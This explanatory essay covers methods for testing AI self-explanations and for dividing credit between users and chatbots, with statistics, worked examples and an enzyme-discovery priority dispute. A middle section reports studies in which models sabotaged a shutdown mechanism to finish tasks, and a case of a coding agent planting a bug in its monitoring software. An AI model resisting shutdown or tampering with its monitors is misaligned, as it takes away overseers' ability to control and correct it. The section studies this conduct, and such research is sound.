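Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a modified question. They then read GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

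Participants always saw the explanation second, so some of their extra confidence may have come from considering the same question again. But their written reasons suggest that the explanations themselves could mislead. One participant read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than some others and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

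Language models seem to get more out of such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict the answers of a group of 18, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and some of the predictors themselves. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of these areas, the cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Their measure compares the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation, as a share of the possible improvement:

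G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, G is 10/30, or 33 per cent. For the 18 models, G ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. These results are good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about how a model decides. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users.

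Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so a reader who had accepted that principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

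Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors, so these results don't settle how much people learn from explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped model judges much more than they helped people, but the gains are hard to compare because the judges could decline to guess when they had too little information. A person may also ignore the explanation and predict from general knowledge, a problem that *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises for all tests of this kind. Asking questions that the model answers in unusual ways would reduce this problem, because general knowledge would lead to wrong predictions.

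### Did it want to reassure me?

Beliefs about a model's intentions can go through the same test. Suppose an anxious traveller has 70 minutes to change planes and asks a chatbot whether that is enough. It replies that he will be fine, and he tells a friend that it wanted to reassure him. But the reply may have had nothing to do with his anxiety, because 70 minutes may simply be enough. To separate these explanations, the evaluator varies the anxiety and the time independently and generates 50 replies to each version. The number of replies that say he will make the connection might be:

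| Traveller's message | 70 minutes | 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Says he is very anxious | 46 | 31 |
| Doesn't mention his feelings | 45 | 6 |

With 25 minutes, mentioning anxiety raises the number from 6 to 31, so the model does tend to reassure anxious people, even when the facts don't support it. With 70 minutes, mentioning anxiety makes almost no difference. So the traveller is right that the model has this tendency, but it probably doesn't explain the reply he received, because a calm traveller would have received the same one. If the bottom right number had also been close to 31, the results would have suggested that the model is poor at estimating how long it takes to change planes, not that it tends to reassure people.

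The anxious message must not contain an opinion such as "I'm going to miss it", because the model might agree with it. The traveller should also write down his predictions before he sees the replies. If he gets 80 per cent right, and people who know nothing about the supposed motive get 60, G for his theory is 50 per cent. Even a perfect score would only show that "it wants to reassure people" is a good summary of the model's behaviour, not that anything in the model resembles a wish.

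*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* applies the same kind of test to behaviour that many readers would attribute to a desire to survive. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. Across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, this behaviour changed with how clearly the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown and where in the prompt they appeared.

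Other researchers then used a similar setup to distinguish a drive to survive from a drive to finish the task, running 1,000 trials per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that requesting the next one would shut it down. Without any instruction about shutdown, it made the request immediately in only 7 per cent of trials. Even trying to save its work first counted as disobeying. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised the figure to 84 per cent, and adding that this instruction took priority over everything else raised it to 100. It stayed at 100 when the researchers also said that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

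The most informative condition used the original instructions but scheduled the shutdown for after the task. A model trying to survive would still have had a reason to resist, while one trying only to finish the task would not. The model complied every time. The results with clearer instructions are weaker evidence, because a model with a mild preference for survival might still obey an explicit order. The traces also suggested that the model sometimes suspected a trick, so it may not have believed anything would really happen to it.

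It is difficult to change the supposed motive without changing anything else. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, consider a coding agent that has put a bug into the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused. After investigating several cases of suspicious behaviour, they found that reading the trace was a good way to form hypotheses, but that carefully changing the prompt or the surroundings was by far the best way to check them. They warn that it can be hard to tell what such a change has altered. For example, an instruction that makes shutdown the priority removes a conflict between two goals, but it also draws attention to the shutdown and may make the situation look more like a test.

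Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it has automated part of this work with CHIVE, a system that searches for prompt changes that alter a model's behaviour. A second model then reads a transcript and judges whether a particular change would alter the behaviour. Some of the models making these predictions also had tools for reading the first model's internal activity, but none of them did better than one that saw only the transcript. Training models on the results of earlier changes considerably improved their predictions about their own behaviour, even in settings the training had not covered.

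## Dividing a joint result between person and model

An evaluator who replaces a model's replies with empty ones measures how much the real replies added for one kind of user and one kind of scorer. The same replies might have added more or less with a better-informed user or a stricter scorer. To divide a joint result, the evaluator therefore has to vary the replies, the user and the scorer together, and then choose a rule for dividing the part of the result that they produce only in combination.

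### A worked example

In an invented experiment, several hundred people ask a chatbot why a boiler keeps switching itself off. Half of them, chosen at random, get a model's real replies. The others get stock phrases in random order, such as "Yes, that would explain it" and "I don't think so." The evaluator has told half of each group what the fault is and asked them to talk as if they didn't know. Each conversation then gets two verdicts on whether the chatbot found the fault, one from the participant and one under a strict key. The scores are the shares of conversations in which the chatbot gets the credit, and together they give all eight values of Y(m, u, r):

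| Replies | User | Strict key | Participant scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Uninformed | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Empty | Informed | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Real | Uninformed | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Real | Informed | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Empty replies earn some credit even under the strict key, because a user sometimes guesses the fault just before a phrase that confirms it. Informed users do this more often, since they accidentally reveal the answer in questions such as "Could it be the pressure valve?"

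Under the strict key, the model's contribution is 0.25 with uninformed users and 0.50 with informed ones. When participants do the scoring, it is 0.30 and 0.40. Someone using the strict key could therefore accurately report a contribution of either 25 or 50 points, depending on which users they chose. The model contributes more with informed users because it can turn a hint into a full diagnosis, which stock phrases can't do. The increase is smaller when participants score, since they already give the empty replies a good deal of credit.

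One way to get a single figure for each party is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group. The evaluator starts from the lowest condition (empty replies, uninformed user, strict key) and switches to real replies, an informed user and a participant scorer one at a time. There are six possible orders, and what each switch adds depends on when it happens:

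| Order of switching | Model adds | User adds | Scorer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, user, scorer | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Model, scorer, user | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| User, model, scorer | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| User, scorer, model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Scorer, model, user | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Scorer, user, model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The averages add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. The model's share is therefore about 44 per cent, the user's 31 per cent and the scorer's 25 per cent.

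These percentages look more definite than they are. The user and the model each get a Shapley value of one half on the two-step puzzle, which needs both of them, and also on the puzzle that either could solve alone.

The average also includes conditions that may not matter to anyone. A hospital that wants software to sort letters overnight should look at the score of 0.30, which was for real replies with no informed user and a strict key. The model's average of 0.35 includes results it achieved with hints from users, which it won't get overnight.

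The average also depends on the choice of control, which it doesn't show. If the evaluator had used replies transplanted from similar conversations instead of stock phrases, all four scores with empty replies might have been 0.10 higher. The model's Shapley value would then be 0.25 instead of 0.35, although the model and its replies were the same. Anyone who publishes such averages should publish the eight scores with them.

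### Several users and several models

Users differ in skill, so a study has to separate differences between users from differences between models. Suppose Ana gets 80 per cent of her questions right with model A, and Ben gets 60 per cent with model B. The 20-point gap may come from the models, the people or both. Asking Ana and Ben more questions would make their scores more precise but would not help explain the gap.

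They can explain it by swapping models. If Ana gets 75 per cent with model B and Ben gets 65 per cent with model A, then each person does 5 points better with A, and Ana does 15 points better than Ben with either model. This is a *crossed design*, in which each model has several users and each user works with several models. With many users and questions, the evaluator can fit a statistical model such as

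log-odds of success = μ + Mₖ + Uᵢ + Tⱼ + (UM)ᵢₖ + (UT)ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, Mₖ is the effect of model k, Uᵢ is the effect of user i, and Tⱼ is the effect of item (question) j. The last two terms are interactions, which allow a user to do unusually well with a particular model or on a particular question. The user and item terms are *random effects*, meaning the evaluator treats these users and questions as a sample and estimates how much such users and questions vary in general.

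Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each person in ChatBench to either Llama or GPT-4o. With hundreds of users per model, differences in skill roughly average out, so the comparison between the models is fair. But nobody used both, so the data cannot show whether the people who did well with Llama would also have done well with GPT-4o.

The interaction between user and question is harder to estimate, because a single correct answer could reflect either the person's talent for that question or luck. Asking again doesn't help if the person remembers the first attempt, so the evaluator can write several versions of each question with different numbers or names. The evaluator should also vary the order of the models from user to user, since people may carry habits from the first model to the second.

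The log-odds in the equation are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Statisticians prefer them for right-or-wrong answers because adding effects on this scale never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. The choice of scale can change the interaction, however. In the boiler experiment under the strict key, real replies add 25 points and an informed user adds 15. Together they add 65, so the interaction is 25 points. Adding the two separate effects on the log-odds scale predicts a joint score of 67 per cent, close to the actual 70, so the interaction almost disappears. When participants do the scoring, the interaction is only 10 points, but adding the effects on the log-odds scale predicts 75 per cent and the actual score is 85. The condition with the smaller interaction in percentage points therefore has the larger one in log-odds. Anyone who claims that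 person and model achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects should state which scale was used to add them.

### How many conversations

A rough calculation shows what such a study costs. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For success rates near one half, the number of independent conversations needed in each condition is

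n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392

Conversations by the same person are not independent, because a skilled user tends to succeed repeatedly. If each person has k conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the evaluator should multiply the sample size n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs about 745 conversations, or 75 people.

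Detecting an interaction takes more conversations, since the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. An interaction of 10 points requires 784 independent conversations in each of four conditions, or 3,136 in all. With the factor of 1.9, the total is nearly 6,000, about the size of ChatBench's main study. An interaction of 25 points requires only about 950, including the factor. The factor is too high if the same people take part in all four conditions, because their differences in skill then largely cancel out.

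Adding users can't make up for having too few questions. If the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 20 questions estimates the effect for other questions of the same kind with a standard error of at least 4.5 points, no matter how many people take part. With 100 questions, this minimum falls to 2 points.

### A separate skill of working with a model

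Someone who is good at physics may be bad at getting physics answers out of a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, set out to measure the two abilities separately. They used a Bayesian form of item response model, so that a person who happened to get hard questions isn't marked down for it. In its simplest form, a model with two abilities looks like this:

log-odds that person i solves question j alone = θᵢ − bⱼ

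log-odds that person i solves question j with model k = κᵢ + aₖ − bⱼ

A person's solo ability is θᵢ and their collaborative ability is κᵢ, while bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aₖ is the help that model k gives the average user. If the two abilities were the same, separating them would not improve predictions of people's answers. Researchers test this by comparing a statistical model that gives each person a single ability with one that gives each person two. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that on Riedl and Weidmann's data the measure of predictive accuracy was 50.9 higher with two abilities, about five times its standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence that the abilities differ, although they may still be related.

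Riedl and Weidmann report that, across 667 participants, working with GPT-4o raised success by 29 percentage points and working with Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with low ability gained the most, though people with high ability still did best overall. Some of the difference in gains is unavoidable, because people who already answer nearly everything correctly have little room to improve.

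Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are gains over people working alone. The synergy ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend is a harder test because it compares the joint score with the higher of the two solo scores. The choice of baseline matters for the mathematics and physics scores in ChatBench, where users did better with GPT-4o than alone but worse than GPT-4o did by itself.

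Collaborative ability correlated with *theory of mind*, the capacity to work out what others know and think. Users who were better at this did better when working with the model, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking affected the quality of the model's replies. This is plausibly because a user who keeps in mind what information the chatbot lacks will supply it, as the bakery owner could have done by mentioning the school.

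The study measured theory of mind without changing it, so it does not show that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results. People who consider what a chatbot knows may also write more carefully in general. Riedl and Rosas report that users with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the model, but the estimate (−0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70) is too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit or harm.

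Riedl and Weidmann's data very probably come from ChatBench, though their abstract describes the source only as a human–AI benchmark. Both papers use the same two models, include physics and moral reasoning among their subjects, and had some participants answer the same question first alone and then with the model. The number of participants doesn't quite match. ChatBench's main study had 650 and its two pilots another 160, so Riedl and Weidmann may have used part of the combined set. If the data are the same, their results are a new analysis of Chang and colleagues' experiment and not independent confirmation of it.

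In that case each person also worked with only one model, so a high κ may reflect skill with chatbots in general or a good fit with that model, and it is impossible to tell which. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that an effect specific to a pair cannot be identified when each person has a single AI partner.

A crossed study with more models would help, but a handful might not be enough. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns that item response methods can distort claims about AI benchmarks when the set of models is small or their abilities are not normally distributed. This warning applies more to rankings of models than to Riedl and Weidmann's estimates for hundreds of people. Evaluators could also measure what users believe about the model, using the item response framework that Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Capturing Humans' Mental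 Models of AI*. Estimating both beliefs and collaborative ability for the same people would show whether those with high collaborative ability judge more accurately what the model can do.

### Unique, shared and joint information

*Partial information decomposition* can distinguish a puzzle that needs both parties from one that either can solve, which Shapley values cannot do. It measures how much information each party has about the answer and whether they have the same information. It starts from *mutual information*, written I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

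Let H be what the human contributes, A what the AI contributes and Y the outcome. The information that H and A together carry about Y has four parts:

I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y)

Un(H) and Un(A) are unique information, which only one party has. Red is redundant information, which either party could provide. Syn is synergistic information, which is available only to someone who has both H and A. The information that one party carries alone consists of its unique part and the redundant part:

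I(H; Y) = Un(H) + Red(H, A; Y)

I(A; Y) = Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y)

Suppose a parcel is in the left locker if two fair coins match and in the right locker if they differ. The user has seen only the first coin, and the model has a record of only the second. Knowing how the first coin landed leaves the chances of left and right at one half each, so I(H; Y) = 0. The same is true of the second coin, so I(A; Y) = 0. The two coins together determine the location, so I(H, A; Y) = 1 bit. Since none of the parts can be negative, the unique and redundant parts must all be zero. The whole bit is therefore synergistic, and it makes no sense to ask whether the user or the model supplied the answer.

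Most cases are less clear. The three equations contain four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them separately, and they disagree about how to define redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of I(H; Y) and I(A; Y). Riedl and Rosas say this is standard for normally distributed variables but may be unsuitable for others. This definition can give a positive redundancy for unrelated sources.

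The common definition can give odd results. Suppose a house is on one of two streets and has one of two numbers, with all four addresses equally likely. The user knows the street and the model knows the number. Each has one bit about the full address, so the definition gives one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy. Most people would say that each party had one unique bit and that they shared nothing, which would leave no synergy.

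Riedl and Rosas apply a different definition to another case. In everyday terms, an office approves a permit only if two forms are in order, and each form has an even chance of being in order. If the user has seen one form and the model the other, together they have 0.81 bits of information about the decision. Under the common definition, 0.50 of those bits are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas instead count the most that someone could reveal about the decision without revealing anything about either form by itself. That amount is 0.31 bits, over a third less, and someone can reveal it by disclosing only whether the two forms are in the same state.

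More theory is unlikely to end the dispute, because some of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict one another. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing a definition that suits the problem, stating which one was used, and checking the result against a second definition. They also warn that estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate synergy.

### Does the gain belong to the pair?

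Riedl and Rosas apply this framework to Riedl and Weidmann's results. They mention that the earlier study estimated the decomposition directly and found positive synergy, but they argue by elimination themselves. If unique and redundant information cannot account for all of the users' improvement, the remainder must be synergy.

They first argue that users were not just expressing what they already knew, citing the difference between solo and collaborative ability and users' improvement on questions that neither party had solved alone. They then rule out simple copying by looking only at questions that the model could not solve alone. Its solo answers to those questions carry almost no information about success, so I(A; Y), which is an upper bound on Un(A), is close to zero. Users still did better on them with the model than without it (an estimated effect of 0.80, with an interval from 0.59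 to 1.01). The users who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the ones that the model could solve (a correlation of 0.80).

Redundancy is also close to zero on questions that people could hardly ever solve alone. Under every accepted definition, it is at most the smaller of I(H; Y) and I(A; Y), so when either is close to zero, the choice of definition makes little difference.

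The step about copying is weaker, because a model's replies in a conversation can differ from its solo answers. When ChatBench users correctly answered questions that the model almost always got wrong alone, the model had given the right answer in nearly half of those conversations. A user could therefore have gained by copying the model, even on a question that counts as unsolvable for the AI.

Having a second attempt is another possible explanation for users' improvement. Someone who gives up a wrong answer to a question with four options and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. To measure this effect, researchers would need people to answer twice without using a model in between. Riedl and Rosas report that users went from a wrong solo answer to a right joint one on 17 to 19 per cent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 per cent of the hardest. If these are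 percentages of all answers, part of the difference arises because people start with more wrong answers to change on hard questions.

The most important disagreement is over what counts as synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that a chatbot may only have drawn out something its user already knew, but argue that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge was missing from the user's solo answers. By that standard, the bakery owner's diagnosis is a joint achievement, even though the reply never mentioned the school.

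Whether the definition implies this depends on what A stands for. If A records only whether a conversation took place, the synergy is positive, as in the permit case, because the diagnosis needed both the owner's memory of the school and a conversation. If A is the content of the reply, and any friendly question would have reminded her, the synergy is zero because the content made no difference. Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not determine how to choose the parts of a system. For a claim about the model's reasoning, A should be the content of the reply, and the evaluator can test its effect by comparing real replies with empty ones.

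Their analysis does support the narrower conclusion that collaborative ability seems to be a general skill rather than a knack for certain questions. Differences between users in how they coped with easy and hard questions did not improve the predictions. Riedl and Rosas infer that only the human was adapting to the partner. As in the boiler experiment, effects that add up on one scale can still combine to more than their sum in the results.

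### When the pair beats its better member

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the stricter meaning of synergy, which requires the final decisions to be more accurate than both the person's alone and the AI system's alone. It describes each case with three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which stand for the person's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision, in that order. In a 101 case, the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right.

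The difference between the final accuracy and the AI's accuracy is

Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110)

and the difference between the final accuracy and the person's is

Pr(011) − Pr(100) + Pr(001) − Pr(110)

Synergy exists exactly when both are positive. If the final decision always matches the person and AI's judgement when they agree, the last two terms of each line are zero, and synergy exists exactly when two conditions hold. *Human correction* requires 101 to be more common than 010, so that when the person overrules the AI, the AI was usually wrong. *Algorithmic correction* requires 011 to be more common than 100, so that when the AI's view prevails over the person's, the person was usually wrong.

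These conditions are the definition of synergy rearranged, so they cannot predict it before the final decisions are in. Their use is in locating a failure. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven studies of clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's suggestion and then decided. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts and show how often clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right. All figures are percentages:

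| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept right answer | Gave up wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 91 | 16 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 37 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 85 | 34 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 34 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 64 | 77 |
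| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 81 |

Only the last three studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a *dominance trap*, in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it.

The counts suggest instead that the four failures occurred because clinicians kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They were not giving in to it, since they also kept 85 to 91 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong. A more accurate system makes human correction harder to achieve even if clinicians behave as before, because more of the suggestions they overrule are right. Clinicians may also have held on to their answers because they had to commit to one first. The two studies in which clinicians gave up wrong answers at the highest rates used a real AI system,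 while the other five simulated it, but the tasks and the clinicians differed too.

These patterns show whose answer was kept, but not whose reasoning produced it. A clinician who corrects a wrong answer may have followed the suggestion blindly or looked at the scan again and found the fracture, and the pattern is 011 either way. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions would help distinguish these cases, as false hints do with a model.

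The pattern 001, in which both parties are wrong alone and right together, can also occur more easily in a conversation. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the clinician has to reject an answer that both parties gave, and the pattern occurred in 10 of 288 decisions in the X-ray study. On an open question, the user and the model may each have a different half of the solution. Solving the two-step puzzle together is an example, and so is finding the parcel when each party has seen only one of the coins.

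## Crediting results reached in long exchanges

Measuring by experiment how much the person and the model each contributed to a result takes many conversations, but some of the boldest claims about what a model can do rest on one long collaboration that produced a proof, a program or a discovery. The person who took part can't repeat the collaboration without knowing the answer, and someone else would take the conversation in a different direction. An evaluator can still use the transcript to trace each idea the result needed to whoever introduced it, then test whether the model reaches that idea without help.

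### Keeping the record

A retired engineer who plans to spend three weeks designing a quieter fan with a chatbot, for example, should write down what she already knows and suspects before her first message, and give a dated copy to someone else. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether she had already thought of spacing the blades unevenly or got the idea from a reply.

She then has to keep everything, including the replies she regenerated and the messages she reworded. Each of these starts a new branch, and a chat window normally displays one branch at a time, so a copy of the screen leaves out the alternatives she rejected. The record must also include the model version, the files she uploaded, the web pages the model opened, and anything the software carried over from earlier chats.

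When the design is finished, an auditor works backwards from it and lists each idea it would fail without. The auditor marks where each idea first appears, who introduced it and who decided to pursue it. The decision matters because a model may offer ten suggestions, nine of them useless, and the engineer may pick the useful one because she knows about fans.

Finally, the auditor reruns the conversation many times from the opening message, replacing everything the user typed later with "go on", and counts how often each idea still appears. The auditor should use the same model and do this soon, because developers withdraw old models and may train new ones on the published design. The model must also have no access to web pages that describe the result.

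### What Nim's teachers did not notice

Psychologists developed a way of coding such records in the 1970s, when several groups were reporting that apes could form sentences in sign language. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes a study of a young chimpanzee called Nim, who learned 125 signs from his teachers. Over about a year and a half, the teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs. Nim seemed to follow rules of word order. For example, when he combined a verb with "me" or "Nim", he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times.

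Three and a half hours of video changed the researchers' minds. They compared Nim's signing with the speech of children at a similar stage, taken from an earlier study. The figures are percentages of all utterances:

| Type of utterance | Nim | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Came straight after the adult's | 87 | 69 |
| Repeated some or all of the adult's signs or words and added nothing | 34 | 18 |
| Repeated some and added others | 7 | 21 |

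Terrace and colleagues report that 39.1 per cent of the chimpanzee Nim's utterances that came straight after his teacher's, or about 34 per cent of all his utterances, repeated the teacher's signs without adding any. In the children used for comparison, pure repetition fell to 2 per cent as their speech developed. When Nim did add signs, they were mostly a few that suit almost any request, such as "me", "you", "hug" and "eat". Similarly, an auditor should not credit a chatbot with reasoning when it repeats the user's idea and adds only that it is promising.

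Neither Nim's teachers nor the many fluent signers who observed him had noticed how much his signing depended on the teachers' signing. Other projects had the same problem. The chimpanzee Washoe was known for signing "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup. On film, her teacher points to the doll and then to the cup, in the order an English sentence would need, and Washoe signs only "my" and "drink" without further prompting.

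Terrace and colleagues conclude from video that the teacher's previous utterance prompted most of Nim's, but this evidence is weaker because it rests largely on timing. We can infer from their figures that about half of Nim's utterances that came straight after the teacher's contained none of the teacher's signs. Nim wasn't copying the teacher in these cases, but the ideas weren't necessarily his own, because a question can prompt an answer without containing it.

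Gillespie-Lynch (2011) objects that bonobos, chimpanzees and children all rely on imitation and joint construction of utterances, and that these behaviors distinguish earlier stages of learning from later ones rather than apes from humans. This is the parity objection again, and an auditor can answer it by also coding a conversation between two people working on a similar problem.

For individual signs, Terrace and colleagues used three other categories, which carry over well to ideas. An *imitative* sign repeats the teacher's previous utterance. A *prompted* sign follows a partial version of the sign. The sign for "Nim" is made by drawing two fingers down the temple, so a teacher might prompt it by extending two fingers from a fist. A *spontaneous* sign doesn't occur in the teacher's previous utterance. The percentages in the table are for whole utterances, not for these three categories.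 The researchers counted a sign as learned only after three observers had independently reported a spontaneous use and Nim had used it spontaneously on five days in a row.

### Coding a short proof

To use the categories on a chatbot, an auditor needs to check the whole conversation, because a language model's input can include all of it. Nim's teachers looked only at the previous utterance. An idea should count as spontaneous only if none of the user's earlier messages or files contained it or hinted at it.

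In an invented conversation, a student asks a chatbot to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The chatbot calculates the first few values (0, 6, 24 and 60) and concludes that the claim is true. The student objects that examples aren't a proof and suggests factorising the expression. The chatbot rewrites it as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and adds that these are three consecutive numbers. The student says that at least one of them must be even. The chatbot repeats this, adds that one of them must be a multiple of 3, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6. The student asks whether that last step is safe, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The chatbot replies that it is safe here because 2 and 3 have no common factor.

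| Idea the proof needs | First appearance | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise the expression | The student's suggestion | Prompted |
| The factors are consecutive numbers | A reply | Spontaneous |
| One factor is even | The student's remark | Imitative |
| One factor is a multiple of 3 | A reply | Spontaneous or prompted |
| 2 and 3 have no common factor | A reply to the student's doubt | Prompted |

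The first idea counts as prompted because the student named the method and the chatbot carried it out. The fourth is harder to code because the student never mentioned multiples of 3, but the goal of reaching 6 and the statement that one factor is even were almost enough to suggest them. Two people should therefore code the transcript separately and report how often they agree. When Terrace and colleagues compared the teachers' reports with an independent observer's, agreement ranged from 77 to 94 per cent.

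If the student now asks for a clean version of the proof and posts it online, all five ideas will appear to be the chatbot's. It would also be wrong to say the chatbot supplied two-fifths of the proof, because the ideas aren't equally difficult. Most of the argument follows easily once someone has factorised the expression.

The codes show where an idea came from in this conversation. Finding out whether the model needed the help requires rerunning the conversation without the student's suggestions.

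A "spontaneous" proof may not be original. This one appears in textbooks, so the model may be reproducing a proof it was trained on. Originality hardly matters for a homework problem, but it matters a great deal when a company announces a discovery and another research group says it got there first.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for such an enzyme sits beside another gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.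 Its function is still unknown.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed repeats while looking at raw DNA. It counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory.

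A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that they had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings about the enzymes in the process. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

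The dispute is about both who found the system first and how Claude came to find it. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could settle who was first. Even if the Copenhagen group was years ahead, Claude may have learned nothing from its work, since research groups often reach the same result independently.

Some of the ideas have a documented source, while others depend on the word of one side:

| Idea | Earliest known source |
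|---|---|
| Search for unusual reverse transcriptases | Anthropic's scientists |
| One of these viruses has such an enzyme, with a non-coding region beside its gene | A paper published in 2021 |
| The DNA beside the gene is a row of repeats | A Claude agent, according to Anthropic; the Copenhagen group over a year earlier, according to Mestre |
| The enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring gene belong together | The same two claims |
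| The repeats produce separate short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests |

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* is the source for the 2021 paper, which it says appeared in the *Journal of Virology*. The dispute is therefore mainly about the third and fourth ideas. Anthropic has the right kind of evidence on the third. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that Claude recognised the repeats in the session transcripts by reading the DNA directly. It also reports internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that the agent noticed the pattern in the data, but a model that had already learned about ART from somebody's drafts might produce the same signals and a similar transcript.

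An auditor would first want the agents' exact instructions. Zimmer reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not publish their exact prompts. Yoon and colleagues explain in their introduction that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNAs encoded beside them, so an expert would know to look at the neighbouring DNA. If the instructions or the five examples directed the agents to that DNA, the auditor should code the third and fourth ideas as prompted, even if nobody intervened during the 21 hours.

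An outside auditor would need Anthropic's training records to find out whether Mestre's work reached the model. Without them, the auditor could look in the Copenhagen drafts for details that nobody could work out from DNA, such as the group's own name for the system or the result of an unpublished experiment. If Claude can supply several of these details when given the enzyme's sequence, the drafts or something based on them probably reached its training data. If it can't, that is only weak evidence against a leak, because a model may learn the main idea without retaining the details.

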